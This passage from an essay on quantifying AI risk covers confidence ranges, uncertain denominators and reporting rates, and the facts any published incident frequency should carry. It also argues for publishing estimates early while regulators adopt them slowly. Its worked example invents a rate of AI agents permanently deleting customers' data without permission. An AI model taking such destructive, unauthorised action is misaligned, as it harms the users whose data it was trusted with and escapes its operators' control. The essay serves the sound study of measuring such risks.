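The exact 95% Poisson limits for a count of 50 are 37.1 and 65.9, which give a frequency between 0.19% and 0.33%. This range would understate the uncertainty if the 10,000 were a consultant's estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three either way and only 5–20% of incidents reached the database.

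| What the range includes | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 0.19% | 0.33% | 1.8 |
| Uncertain system count and reporting | 0.42% | 15% | 36 |
| All three | 0.31% | 20% | 64 |

The original estimate of 0.25% is below the entire final range, because it silently assumed that every incident was reported.

The extremes occur only if all the errors are in the same direction. If the analyst treats every value in the two assumed ranges as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the central 95% of results runs from about 0.6% to 10%, which is still a 17-fold range. Choosing a logarithmic scale is also a judgement.

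With 5,000 incidents among a million systems, the Poisson limits would tighten to 0.24% and 0.26%, but the 36-fold uncertainty from the system count and reporting would remain.

A published example comes from Srivastava and Sah, who analyse the trading firm Knight Capital's $440 million loss. They assume a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 0.9 chance that a failure leads to harm, and infer that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing:

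440 ÷ (0.9 × 500) = 0.98

If the assumed exposure were $1 billion, the same calculation would give 49%. Neither figure measures how often deployments fail, because the $440 million is what the firm lost after one failed. To find the failure rate, someone would have to count the deployments that went well.

### A minimum record for a published frequency

A reader could have caught these problems if the number had come with a few facts about its origin. The table lists the facts that any published AI frequency should include, with examples from the invented figures above for AI agents deleting customers' data.

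| Item | Example entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | An agent permanently deletes data without permission | Readers applying the number to a different event |
| Count | 50, after removing duplicates | A rate with no observed events behind it |
| Exposure | 10,000 systems, possibly 3,333 to 30,000 | A guessed denominator passing as a count |
| Period | Two years, with start and end dates | Old and new systems being mixed |
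| Adjustments and their authors | Reporting probability of 5–20%, from a named panel with its reasons | Corrections that nobody can trace or challenge |
| Range | 0.31–20% a year, including all three uncertainties | A narrow interval that reflects only chance |
| Expiry date | One year, or sooner if the model changes | Use of the number long after conditions change |

If a frequency comes only from experts, the count should read "none". The record should also give the exact question, how many people the organiser approached, how many answered, and each person's answers without names. SaferAI's pilot published its individual answers, so readers can see the widening gap between the groups.

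The expiry date is the easiest item to leave out. SaferAI's method covers the next 12 months, and its ransomware study used the best AI of October 2025 as the current level, so those estimates are due for replacement by December 2026. Criminals' methods also change. Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group that used to encrypt and steal victims' files but increasingly only steals them.

### Publishing rough numbers early

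The best argument for publishing early is that specific numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and consistent yearly statistics show no change, that is strong evidence against the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Murray and colleagues add that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

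Waiting also makes AI's effect harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, data on attacks without it will become harder to find. Estimates will then lack a reliable baseline unless someone has already recorded one.

People may come to treat a rough number as established, as they did with the untraceable hose frequency. This can begin within a single research programme. The 25% baseline in SaferAI's pilot came from forecasters in another study, so the later answers were judgements that depended on an earlier one. In the larger study, reviewers saw a finished baseline model, which may have shifted their own views towards it.

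*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and that the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person who had been asked to look for mistakes. A planning officer who copies a number from a table usually hasn't been asked to check it.

On balance, researchers should publish their estimates early, because secret or unstated estimates are no more accurate and nobody can correct them. Regulators should be slower to put them into rules. Once a legal limit depends on a frequency, any correction changes who complies, and the companies that benefit from the old value will defend it. A rule could state that an expired frequency no longer counts as evidence. Companies that rely on it would then have a reason to supply data for a new one,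 though someone else should calculate it.
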